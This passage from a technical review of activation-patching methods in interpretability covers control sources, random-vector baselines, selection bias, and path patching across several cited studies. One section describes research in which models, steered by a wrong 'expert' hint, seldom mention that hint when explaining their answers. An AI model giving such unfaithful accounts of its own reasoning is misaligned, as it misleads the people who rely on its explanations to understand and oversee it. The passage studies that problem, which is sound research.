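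These two results show that the method can detect some transferable states, but both concern directions in the residual stream, while the negative results concern the outputs of attention heads. The function vector worked only without a competing instruction, and the success against a competing instruction came from one copy of a toy model. Quirke has no example of a head patch that overrides an explicit instruction in a real model, so the patches could have failed because the test was insensitive. The main transfer test also left out MLP layers, directions in the residual stream and larger groups of heads.

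In another experiment, Quirke found a direction in Qwen that separated plus from minus inside expressions such as (a + b) × c, and added it while the model was generating its answer. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials from plus to minus and 0 of 32 from minus to plus, so the upper 95% confidence limit on each true rate is about 11%. The experiment had no positive control at the same layer, so it has the same weakness.

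### The same effect whichever hint the source carried

Eftekharizadeh studied whether a model uses the real cause of its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. This hint made three models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their choice, they seldom mentioned the expert.

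To look for the hint inside the explanation, Eftekharizadeh took 40 questions and copied states from the run in which Qwen3 1.7B answered into the run in which it explained. The score measures how far the patch moved the prediction for the explanation's first token towards the prediction the model would make if the hint named a different wrong option. A score of 1 means the patch moved the prediction as far as changing the hint would.

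A source that carried the original hint scored 0.194, which might pass for evidence that information about the hint had reached the explanation. But a source whose hint named the different option scored 0.189. Eftekharizadeh splits such a pair into a generic part, the average of the two effects, and a cue-specific part, half their difference:

generic = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 = 0.1915

cue-specific = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 = −0.0025

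Nearly all of the effect did not depend on which option the hint named. Eftekharizadeh traced it to misaligned positions. The comparison deleted the hint from a prompt without realigning the later tokens, so patching inserted states from the hint's words at the positions of words in the question.

The corrected experiment replaced the hint with a neutral sentence of the same token length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". Eftekharizadeh also ran a sham version in which the expert recommended a nonexistent option (Z).

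| Comparison | Generic part (95% interval) | Cue-specific part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | −0.005 (−0.050 to 0.035) | −0.001 (−0.020 to 0.011) |
| Impossible option | −0.053 (−0.102 to −0.013) | +0.001 (−0.026 to 0.022) |

With the neutral sentence, neither the generic nor the cue-specific effect was distinguishable from zero. With the impossible option, the generic effect was about ten times as large and its interval excluded zero, even though the patch had transferred no information about the hint. A researcher who used only that comparison and reported only the total effect could have mistakenly reported a successful transfer. The corrected result does not rule out a cue-specific effect about 2% as large as the effect of actually changing the hint.

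Another experiment in the same study shows how little a random-vector control can rule out. In Llama 3.2 3B, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted very accurately which option the hint had named, then erased them from the state. This had a tiny but reliable effect on the explanation, moving it by 0.0028 on the same scale. In all three repetitions, the effect was larger than that of erasing random directions with the same statistics as the model's states. Eftekharizadeh then refitted the directions with scrambled labels, so that they could not encode which option the hint had named. Erasing these directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

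All of these directions had length one, but the amount erasing a direction removes depends on how much of the state lies along it. The scrambled directions removed about as much as the real ones, while the random directions removed about 1.9 times as much. So even the comparison with random directions, which favoured the hint, did not match the size of the edit.

### Keeping the rule and changing the words

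*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) describes a case where controls largely support the claim. The task uses arbitrary words arranged by a rule. Under the rule ABA, the third word in each line repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The model receives some complete lines and must finish another. Earlier research had identified three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads turn words into variables, induction heads predict which variable comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the corresponding word.

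Wessel copied states from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. The matched source shared the base prompt's words. The shuffled source followed the same rule with entirely different words, so it could not supply the answer word. These are the accuracies for the ABA rule when Wessel patched only the induction heads, with 200 prompts in each condition:

| Model | No patch | Matched source | Shuffled source | Share of the gain that survived |
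|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 52% |

In Llama, the induction heads' contribution did not depend on the particular words, but in Gemma and Qwen, between a third and a half of the gain depended on them.

Wessel also patched random heads from outside the circuit, as many as in all three groups together. In Gemma, this lowered accuracy to 9.0%, whereas patching the whole circuit raised it to 87.5%. In Llama, patching the random heads raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 35 for the circuit. A small part of Llama's improvement may therefore have little to do with the circuit.

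The shuffled source still has the same layout as the matched one and gives the model the same ten examples of practice, so showing that the patch carries the rule itself requires changing the rule. Wessel did this with base prompts that contained only the two words to be continued and no examples. Copying induction heads from shuffled ABA sources raised Gemma's rate of giving the first word from 1.0% to 23.0%, and copying them from shuffled ABB sources raised its rate of giving the second word from 7.5% to 36.5%. Both kinds of source had the same layout and lacked the answer word, so neither the layout nor the presence of the answer can explain why they favoured different words. The effect is much smaller than the headline figures of 56% and 73%, which come from matched sources and include the retrieval heads, but it is better evidence about the rule.

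Function vectors passed a random-vector control in the same study. A vector built from ten-example ABA prompts raised Gemma's accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%, while a random vector of equal norm lowered it to 0%.

### When random numbers restore the right answer

Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, found cases where a random vector worked about as well as the real source. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Tai used maths problems that a model solved on their own but got wrong inside a wrapper that led to a wrong number. In the main experiments, Tai copied one layer's state from the plain run into the wrapped run for the first generated token and counted how often the right answer came back.

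A high recovery rate does not show that the copied state carried the solution. Tai proves that recovery rates from this clean source alone cannot establish even that it works better than a random one. Suppose the clean source restores 28% of answers in each of two models, while a random vector restores 28% in one model and none in the other. The clean-source data are identical, so any fixed rule for interpreting them gives the same result for both models, and that result is wrong for one of them. Randomizing the rule cannot bring its worst-case error rate below one half.

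The proof is short, since an experiment without a random source contains no information about what a random source would do. Tai extends the argument to zero vectors and states from other layers. The recovery rates for any three of the four sources do not fully determine the fourth, so a researcher has to run each control whose result matters.

Tai then ran all four, and added a different kind of wrapper for Llama.

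| Source of the patched state | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 (50 problems) | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K (100 problems) | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K (100 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 28% | 40% | 70% |
| Random vector | 24% | 42% | 52% |
| Zero vector | 18% | 20% | 52% |
| Another layer | 22% | 25% | 12% |

Without a patch the rates would be zero, because Tai kept only problems that the model got wrong inside the wrapper. On the 50 MATH-500 problems, the clean source restored 14 answers and random numbers restored 12. The wrong answer was probably fragile, and disturbing the state was often enough to let the model work out the problem properly. A smaller test on 30 GSM8K problems is consistent with this, since states from the same problem restored 60% of answers and states from a different problem restored 43%.

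The zero vector did much worse than the random one on GSM8K, so not just any disturbance is enough there. In Llama, the clean source did better than the random vector by 18 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 28) and better than another layer's state by 58. The same controls can therefore support a claim about the patch's content, although Tai used only one set of random numbers for that result.

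Similar rates don't prove that the clean and random sources are equivalent. On MATH-500 the difference was 4 points, with an interval from −12 to 20. Tai classes a patch as "identity-light" (meaning its specific content matters little) if the upper end of the interval is no higher than 25 points. This margin is generous when the clean source restores only 28% of answers, because the label would still apply if the true difference were 20 points, which would be most of the effect.

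### Choosing a site and scoring it on the same examples

Before running these controls, Tai chose a layer using 30 GSM8K problems, on which the recovery rate in Qwen was 60%. With the layer fixed, two later runs of 100 problems gave 47% and 40%. Chance could explain some of the drop, since the interval around the original figure runs from 42 to 76%. But one should expect a drop when the same examples are used to choose a site and to score it.

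Each measured effect is the true effect plus some error, so picking the largest measurement favours sites with a large positive error. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect on a task, and that each measurement has independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of the 144 measurements will then average about 0.13, or 2.6 standard deviations above zero. A researcher who reports that head's score is reporting only error, and remeasuring the head on fresh examples would give zero on average.

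Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly keep their best-scoring candidate, and measures the curse as the gain on the examples used for selection minus the gain on held-out examples. Using more examples reduces the error and therefore the exaggeration, but searching over more layers, positions and heads increases the exaggeration.

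Adding a control doesn't remove the selection bias. The researcher chose the site because the task-changing source scored well there, without regard to the control's score. Some of the error may be common to both sources and cancel, but the rest inflates the specific effect as well.

The remedy is to split the examples, choose the site using one part, and then run both the task-changing source and the controls at that same site on the other part. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, uses 256 examples for discovery and another 256 for evaluation in its test on the IOI task.

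Held-out examples can also show how precise a claim about location should be. Tai repeatedly split the problems in half and compared the best layer in each half. In the three cases with the clearest localisation, the same layer was best in both halves in 0, 33 and 49% of splits. Broader bands of layers were much more consistent. Layers that restored at least 30% of answers in one half beat the remaining layers by an average of 18 to 45 percentage points in the other half. These data support a claim about a region of the network, but not about a single layer.

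*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* applies the same check to a patch that covers three token positions. Across 200 splits for each of five models, this patch scored 0.11 to 0.39 higher on the recovery scale than the best two-position patch on held-out examples. It scored higher in at least 83% of splits in every model.

Other results did not replicate on separate questions. In Eftekharizadeh's search for components that affect the explanation, the top 24 recovered 2.42 times as much as random ones on one set of questions. On an independent set the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2 Eftekharizadeh had set beforehand. In Llama 3.2 1B, erasing the hint's direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the selection questions, and the interval excluded zero. On the test questions the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

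Eftekharizadeh chose the layer for these directions solely by how accurately its state revealed which option the hint had named, without using patching effects. This avoids the winner's curse, but the method picked layers 2 and 3, where the state is still close to the words of the hint. Those may not be the layers that the explanation draws on.

### Can a control be too strict?

Using a control source assumes that whatever it shares with the task-changing source is a nuisance. This assumption may be wrong if the network represents the task together with its context. A head might represent "add these hours to this time" as one state, with no separate part that means "add". Opiełka and colleagues found something similar in heads that drive the antonym task in one prompt format but whose effect transfers poorly to other formats. A control that changed the format would make those heads look irrelevant,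 although the model does use them.

A version of this objection applies to Quirke's same-computation control. The addition and subtraction prompts shared a template, but the control changed the surface form, so it may have made a larger nuisance change than the addition source did. If so, the negative specific effect of −0.129 would reflect overcorrection and could hide some real transfer of "add". The better evidence for Quirke's reading is that impossible answers and format distractors also rose, which a signal for addition would not explain.

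A control that removes too much can also make a patch look more specific than it is. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* studies prompts that redefine a familiar word, for example by saying that "small" means "big". Its three-position patch restores almost all of the preference for the new meaning. When only the state at the word "big" was replaced with one from another item, recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and average recovery became negative in every model. The other item usually had a different target word as well as a different context, so the drop could come from losing the identity of the word "big" rather than from losing a binding between the new meaning and its context. Separating the two would take a source with the same target word and a different context, as the paper notes.

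A failed transfer is also weak evidence that the information is absent. When a patch fails its control, Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion "not established", because the information could lie in another part of the state, in a form that the patch does not disturb, or in components that nobody tested. Passing the control is not conclusive either. Llama 3.2 1B met Eftekharizadeh's criterion in one experiment, which replaced the state's value along the hint's direction with its value under a different hint. But this edit was roughly three times as large as the one along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as the one along the random directions, so the effect may have come from the size of the edit.

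The objection is therefore a reason not to conclude too early that a mechanism doesn't exist, but it is not evidence that the patch carries the task variable. It is also a reason to match the control to the claim. If the claim is only that a head carries addition within one template, every source, including the controls, can use that template. If the claim is that the head carries addition in general, the result has to hold when the template changes.

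## Sources that change one variable at a time

A control source tests one rival explanation. When a state could carry any of several variables, a researcher can write a separate source prompt for each, which differs from the base prompt in that variable alone. Before patching, the researcher writes down the answer that each hypothesis predicts for each source.

A full factorial design tests every combination of the variables' values, so three variables with two values each require eight prompts. Changing one variable at a time takes fewer prompts, but it can miss a state whose effect appears only when two variables change together.

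### Four predictions about a digit of 255

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used single-change sources to study small transformers that extract digits. Each prompt gives a number N, a number base B and a digit position D, counted from the right and starting at 0. The correct answer is

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. In base 16, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so positions 0 and 1 both hold 15. Position 2 holds 0 because 255 is less than 16² = 256.

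The formula suggests that the network computes B^D, divides N by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. The D token comes after N and B in the prompt, so it has access to both and would be a natural place to store the quotient. The positions that produce the answer could then retrieve the quotient.

Suppose the base prompt has N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, and a researcher patches what the answer positions read from the D token. The predicted answer depends on what that route carries:

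| Source prompt | D only | B^D | Rounded quotient | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100 instead of 255 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| B = 10 instead of 16 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| D = 2 instead of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each prediction assumes the rest of the calculation still uses the base prompt's values. For example, when B = 10 in the source, the rounded quotient is 25, and applying the base prompt's B then gives 25 mod 16 = 9.

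The source that changes D should produce a large effect, but all four hypotheses predict 0, so only the other two sources can distinguish them. A source with D = 0 would be useless here because its answer is also 15. Darade and Thorat used only sources whose answer differed from the base prompt's. If the base prompt had D = 0, changing B could not test for B^D or the quotient, because B⁰ is 1 for any B.

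### A quotient that the answer positions do not read

Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from different random starting points. The transformers correctly answered 99.83% of prompts with combinations of N and B that were absent from the training data.

Linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a state's entries, made the staged calculation look plausible. At the D token they recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A weighted sum of N, B and D themselves predicted the quotient with an R² of only 0.50. But probes could already predict the quotient with substantial accuracy before the networks were trained, so a high R² is weak evidence that a trained network uses the quotient.

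An attention head reads another position through a key vector, which helps determine how much attention that position gets, and a value vector, which supplies the content. At every layer, Darade and Thorat replaced the D token's keys and values with those from a source prompt, but only for the answer positions. They left the D token's own residual stream unchanged. They tested every base prompt with all three kinds of source.

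| Source differs only in | Base answer unchanged | Source's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The "D only" hypothesis predicts this pattern. The D token does not pass a quotient, B^D or a finished answer to the answer positions in a form that affects their output, even though probes can read the quotient and B^D from it almost perfectly. A researcher who ran only the sources that change D would have seen 99.84% and could easily have reported that the route carries the quotient.

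Two further tests fit this account. Blocking the answer positions from reading the D token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking layers 1 to 9 cut it to 35%. The reading that matters therefore happens early, before most of a long calculation could have taken place. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task alone. They found sets that kept 93% accuracy with about a fifth of the candidate connections, and in these sets N, B and D reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes.

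The experiments don't show what happens after the three inputs arrive. The answer positions may well divide N by B^D themselves, and Darade and Thorat don't claim otherwise. The patch also doesn't show how the network encodes D, because any code that gives each digit position a distinct value predicts the same answers.

### Scoring a hypothesis over many patches

Interchange intervention accuracy turns such comparisons into one number. The researcher writes the hypothesised algorithm as a program and says which part of the network holds each of its variables. For every pair of prompts, the researcher patches the network and makes the matching substitution in the program, which means running the program on the source, taking the variable's value and inserting it into the run on the base. Geiger and colleagues define the score as the proportion of patches after which the network and the program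 give the same output:

accuracy = patches with matching outputs / all patches

If every source is identical to its base, the score reduces to ordinary agreement between the network and the program.

In the digit task, the "D only" hypothesis scores (100 + 100 + 99.84) / 3 = 99.95% on an equal mix of the three kinds of source. The quotient hypothesis can't score above two thirds on this mix, because it is wrong about every source that changes N. But both hypotheses score 99.84% on the sources that change D.

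A high score is therefore evidence against a rival hypothesis only if the rival predicts different outputs on the same pairs. An average score can also hide a failure. If nine tenths of the sources had changed D and the rest had changed N, the quotient hypothesis would have scored about 90% while failing on every source that changed N. Reporting the score separately for each kind of source avoids this.

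### Predicting an answer that neither run gives

A prediction is stronger if copying the source's answer could not satisfy it. Geiger and colleagues use a toy task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two results.

Suppose the base is triangle–triangle and triangle–square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The source is square–triangle and triangle–triangle, which is also "false". Copying the result of the first comparison from the source into the base makes both comparisons "no match", so the algorithm predicts "true", although both runs answer "false" without the patch. Copying the source's final answer would give "false", but random damage could also produce "true", since there are only two possible answers.

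*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) used a version with more answers to test Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer language model. Each prompt contained a table assigning letters to four languages, then a short passage, and asked for the letter of the passage's language. The base and source prompts had separately randomised tables.

Suppose the base passage is Japanese, and the table in its prompt assigns K to Japanese and Z to Turkish. The source passage is Turkish, and the table in its prompt assigns M to Turkish. Without patching, the model should answer K on the base prompt and M on the source prompt. If the patch transfers only the language, the model should look up Turkish in the base prompt's table and answer Z. If the patch transfers a finished answer, it should push the model towards M.

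The letter Z appears in the base prompt, so a disrupted model might pick it by accident. Mazaheri therefore subtracted the average rate of the two remaining wrong letters. A patch that left the model choosing at random among the four letters would then score zero on average. Comparing with the unpatched run instead would give such a patch about 0.25, a mistake that had produced six false positives in one of Mazaheri's own runs.

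These are the results for 150 pairs of prompts, with ranges over three random ways of assigning sources to bases:

| Patched layer | Excess rate of the predicted letter | Base answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | no detectable effect | 91–93% |
| 36 | 0.07–0.11 | 81% |
| 39 | 0.30–0.40 | 55% |
| 42 | 0.32–0.38 | 53% |
| 45 | 0.23–0.34 | 45% |
| 48–57 | 0.14–0.32 | 17–21% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the late patches moved many answers to letters that the language hypothesis doesn't predict. The four rates have to add up to 1, so each of the two remaining wrong letters got about 16 to 23% of the answers in layers 48 to 57, compared with only about 2 to 5% at layer 39.

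### Late patches that transplant an answer

Mazaheri also tested whether patching transferred the source's language or its answer by excluding 8 of the 60 pairs. In those 8, the two tables happened to assign the same letter to the source's language, so copying the source's answer would also produce the predicted letter. Without them, the rate of the predicted letter barely changed at layer 39 (43.3% to 44.2%) or layer 48 (48.3% to 48.1%), but it fell from 36.7% to 28.8% at layer 57.

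These percentages correspond to 7 of the 8 coinciding pairs and 15 of the other 52. By layer 57, the model was far more likely to give the predicted letter when it was also the source's own answer. In the other pairs, the rate was close to the 25% expected by chance. Mazaheri concludes that a patch this late transfers a nearly finished answer.

In Gemma 4 31B, which has 62 layers, patching layer 37 gave an excess of 0.11 to 0.17, and the model still gave the base answer in about three quarters of cases. Patching deeper layers raised the excess to 0.55–0.65, but the model kept the base answer in only 9 to 15% of cases. A researcher looking for the biggest effect could be drawn to those deeper layers. Mazaheri treats the layer 37 result as interpretable and the deeper results as wholesale copying, and recommends reporting accuracy on the base task next to the effect.

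The choice of source for each base prompt also matters. On a related task, tracking objects as they swap places, Mazaheri repeated a search over 42 components with four random pairings of base and source prompts. The searches found 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, and only 14 appeared in all four. Most of the components that appeared in only some searches were single attention heads with small effects.

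### One source that separates several hypotheses

A source that changes several variables at once can still be informative if each hypothesis predicts a different answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses such sources to study how models retrieve facts, such as who loves which food, from a list in the prompt.

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
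| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the residual stream at the last token from the source to the base. If that state carries the relevant pair's position, which is second, the patched model should answer "jam". If it carries the name Ann, the model should find Ann in the base list and answer "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

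Earlier studies mostly used lists of two or three pairs and supported retrieval by position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to twenty pairs and found a mixture of all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, position alone explained the answers at the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% of those in the middle. Short lists have almost no middle, so the earlier studies were unlikely to reveal this weakness.

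They then fitted a formula combining the three mechanisms to the model's answer probabilities. It scored 0.95 on average on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 from treating every pair in the list as equally likely.

Their first source could not distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the finished answer "pie", because both predict the same output. They therefore added a second source whose answer was "cod", a word missing from the base prompt. A copied answer should still come out as "cod", but a pointer would have nothing to point to. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model didn't answer "cod". When they patched one layer later, it did, which rules out the possibility that the model never names a food that isn't on the list. The state apparently changed from a pointer to an answer within a single layer.

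### Changing the path but not the destination

Researchers can also use a source to test whether a variable is irrelevant, by changing that variable and predicting that the answer will stay the same. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) used this test on a transformer that applies the same four layers repeatedly. Each prompt named a starting entity and ten relations, and the model had to follow the chain using facts it had memorised in training.

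In one experiment, researchers replaced the state that held the entity the model had reached at a chosen point in a chain of relations. Some sources had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. Whole-state patches from these sources at the start of the second to fifth passes switched the model to the answer implied by the source's entity in 84 to 98% of cases. Other sources had reached the same entity through different relations. Patches from these left the original answer in place in 98.33 to 99.52% of cases, or 99.57 to 99.87% when the patch covered only the directions that a probe used to identify entities.

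Neither result would be much evidence alone, because the sources with a different entity had usually also taken a different path, and an unchanged answer could come from a patch that does nothing. Together they are good evidence that the rest of the computation depends on the entity and hardly at all on the path the model took to reach it. However, this evidence comes from one trained model and synthetic facts.

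### Separate swaps for letters and contents

In multiple-choice questions, an option's letter and content are harder to separate because they always appear together. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* alters the original prompt by swapping either the letters or the contents of the options. It then copies states from the original prompt into the altered prompts at the line break after each option. A state can be copied to the option that now has the same content or to the one that now has the same letter.

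| Altered version | State follows | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | content | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Letters swapped | letter | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Contents swapped | content | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Contents swapped | letter | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The numbers are recovery scores based on the original answer's logit. Swapping the letters hardly separates the alternatives. After swapping the contents, recovery in Llama is much better when the state follows the content, but in Qwen it is better when the state follows the letter. Patching only the direction that a probe associates with a correct option produces an effect that follows the letter in both models. The state at the line break seems to carry information about both the letter and the content, in proportions that differ between models.

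The paper's broader conclusion is that a model first picks the winning content and later attaches the letter. The evidence for the first step comes mostly from probes, which could identify the winning content soon after the last option, even when the letters had been shuffled. Patching along the probes' directions had a negligible effect on the answer at that point and became effective only at the final token before the answer. The patches therefore don't show that the early choice controls which letter the model outputs.

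### RAVEL's paired scores

Some variables are easier to separate by changing the question than by changing the source. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this. Swapping Paris for Tokyo changes the country, the language, the continent and much else, so the researcher patches only the part of the state thought to carry one attribute, then asks the model about several.

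If the patched part carries the continent, the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" should now give "Asia", while "People in Paris speak" should still give "French". The benchmark has a score for each requirement:

- Cause is the proportion of questions about the target attribute for which the model gives the source's value.
- Iso, for isolation, is the proportion of questions about other attributes for which the model keeps the original value, averaged over those attributes.

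The overall score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. A patch that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would have a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, while a patch that did nothing would have a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. Both would average 0.5, so the separate scores are more informative than the average.

*SAEBench* (2025) later adopted the same test for sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's state as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any one time. The benchmark trains a mask to select which features to copy from the state for Tokyo to the state for Paris, then measures both the intended change and the unwanted ones.

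### When the sources cannot decide

All of these designs depend on which variables researchers consider. Position seemed sufficient to explain list retrieval until Gur-Arieh and colleagues added two alternatives. Counting the answers that no hypothesis predicts is a partial safeguard. Such answers were almost absent in the digit task but common for the middle pairs in the list task, where they clustered near the predicted position. This suggested that the positional signal was imprecise rather than missing.

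Some variables can't change alone. A city's country determines its continent, so no real source city can be in both Japan and Europe. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may not represent such attributes separately, in which case no patch can score 1 on both Cause and Iso. The quotient in the digit task can't change alone either, since it depends on N, B and D. But the researcher only needs a source on which the competing hypotheses disagree, and changing N provides one because it alters the quotient without altering D or B^D.

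Different algorithms can also agree on every answer, so no test of the network's ordinary answers could distinguish them. Instead of dividing first, a network could find the digit by taking the remainder of N after division by B^(D+1), then dividing by B^D and rounding down. For N = 999, B = 16 and D = 1, the first method divides 999 by 16 and rounds down to get 62, then takes 62 mod 16 = 14. The second takes 999 mod 256 = 231, then divides by 16 and rounds down to get 14.

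A patch could distinguish the two methods if a researcher knew which state held the intermediate result. Suppose the researcher copied that state from a source with D = 0. Under the first method, the patch would transfer 999, and the base run would finish with 999 mod 16 = 7. Under the second method, it would transfer 999 mod 16 = 7, and the base run would divide 7 by 16 and round down to 0. A source that changed only N would not help, because the base run would then give the source's answer under both methods. Darade and Thorat have not identified such a state at the answer positions, so their results fit either method.

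## Carrying a variable and computing it

Suppose a component passes every test described so far. Its state carries the landmark's city and nothing else that can change the output, and the answer follows the city whichever source the researcher uses. The component may still only relay a value that an earlier component computed.

### Why every layer can score 100 percent

The clearest case is a patch that covers all the token positions of one layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this patch reproduces the total effect exactly if the two prompts have equal length and aligned positions. Everything after the layer computes the output from that layer's states and from things both runs share, such as the weights and the position numbers. After the patch, those states are the source run's, so the output is too, and the measure changes by exactly the total effect.

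The proof doesn't depend on what the layer does, so even an extra layer that added nothing to the residual stream would have a recovery of exactly 1. In a 32-layer model, all 32 layers have a recovery of 1 on any task. This is still true when the two prompts differ only in the task variable, so that the patch transfers nothing else.

A patch at a single position has no such guarantee, because the output also depends on the other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. In Pythia-410m, patching both words moved the answer by 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, so a mixture of base and source states moved the answer past its value in the source run. This happened in only one of the seven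 models they tested.

### Separating a direct contribution from a relayed one

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their work on the IOI circuit. It shows which route an effect takes. Suppose a chain has three components, A, B and C, and C produces the output measure. A's output is 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. In one network, B multiplies A's output by 4 and C reads only B's output. In another, B multiplies A's output by 3 and C adds the outputs of A and B.

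1. Run both prompts and save every component's output.
2. To measure A's direct contribution, run the base prompt again with A's source output, but hold B at its base value.
3. To measure what A contributes through B, work out what B would write if only A had its source value. Then run the base prompt with that output for B, while C still receives A's base value.

| Patch | C reads only B | C reads A and B |
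|---|---|---|
| A, with B free to change | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| A directly to C | 0 | 1 |
| A to C through B | 4 | 3 |

Patching A gives 4 in both networks. Only the third row shows directly whether C reads A. In this example, subtracting B's effect from A's would also give the answer, but in a real model B reads many other components that differ between the prompts, so its patching effect includes more than it received from A. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first arrangement mediation and the second amplification.

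Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream. Writing out the whole computation makes the input x appear four times, once for each path:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In an ordinary run, all four copies are the same prompt. Putting the source prompt into x₃ and the base prompt into the other three measures only what f₁ receives from f₀.

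Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head predicts "athan". In the simplest account, the head reads the tokens directly from the embeddings, and one earlier head marks which token came before which. The researchers kept the original text on only those paths in a two-layer model and fed a different text through every other path into the induction heads. The account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, while restricting which tokens could enter them, raised this to 48.6%, which still left about half of the effect unexplained.

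Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits and found the Name Mover Heads. They then patched the paths into the Name Movers' queries (the vectors that determine where a head attends) and found the S-Inhibition Heads.

A head can have a direct path to the output without computing the answer. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, applied a Name Mover's weights to it, and converted the result into vocabulary scores. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This suggests that Name Movers, the heads with the largest positive direct effect on the answer, mostly copy names. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localisation as finding which parts matter, and note that it "does not consider what computations they perform".

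### Finding where a value first appears

Comparing the states before and after a component helps narrow down where a model computes a variable. Suppose a model has to work out 3 × 4 and then add 1, and a researcher suspects that one component computes the product. Using a source prompt with 5 × 6 instead, the researcher patches the residual stream at one position just before the component, then just after it.

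If the first patch has no effect and the second makes the model answer 31, the information needed for the product reached that position through this component. An attention head could have copied the finished product from another position, so the researcher has to repeat the comparison at the positions the head attends to.

If both patches give 31, the earlier state may already have held the product, or it may have held 5 and 6 separately and the component multiplied them afterwards. A whole-state patch transfers the product in either case. The comparison can therefore show where information arrives but miss a step that multiplies two factors at the same position.

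### Causal tracing and where to edit a fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues published causal tracing and ROME. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores clean states. ROME rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues chose that layer using tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should also predict where an edit to that fact works best.

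Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit, measured by how far the edit raised the new answer's probability towards 1. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

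They then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

ROME averaged above 96% success at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. The low success at that layer probably accounts for much of the 0.947 of variance explained by layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little under other measures of success, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases, and for other editing methods and tasks. When they tried erasing or strengthening facts, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. The clearest positive relationship came from an artificial task that gave the editor the same noisy input as tracing.

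Hase and colleagues concluded that we learn different things from tracing and editing. Tracing shows where states carry the fact during a run, and an edit at another layer may override it. They did not conclude that tracing was wrong about the states.

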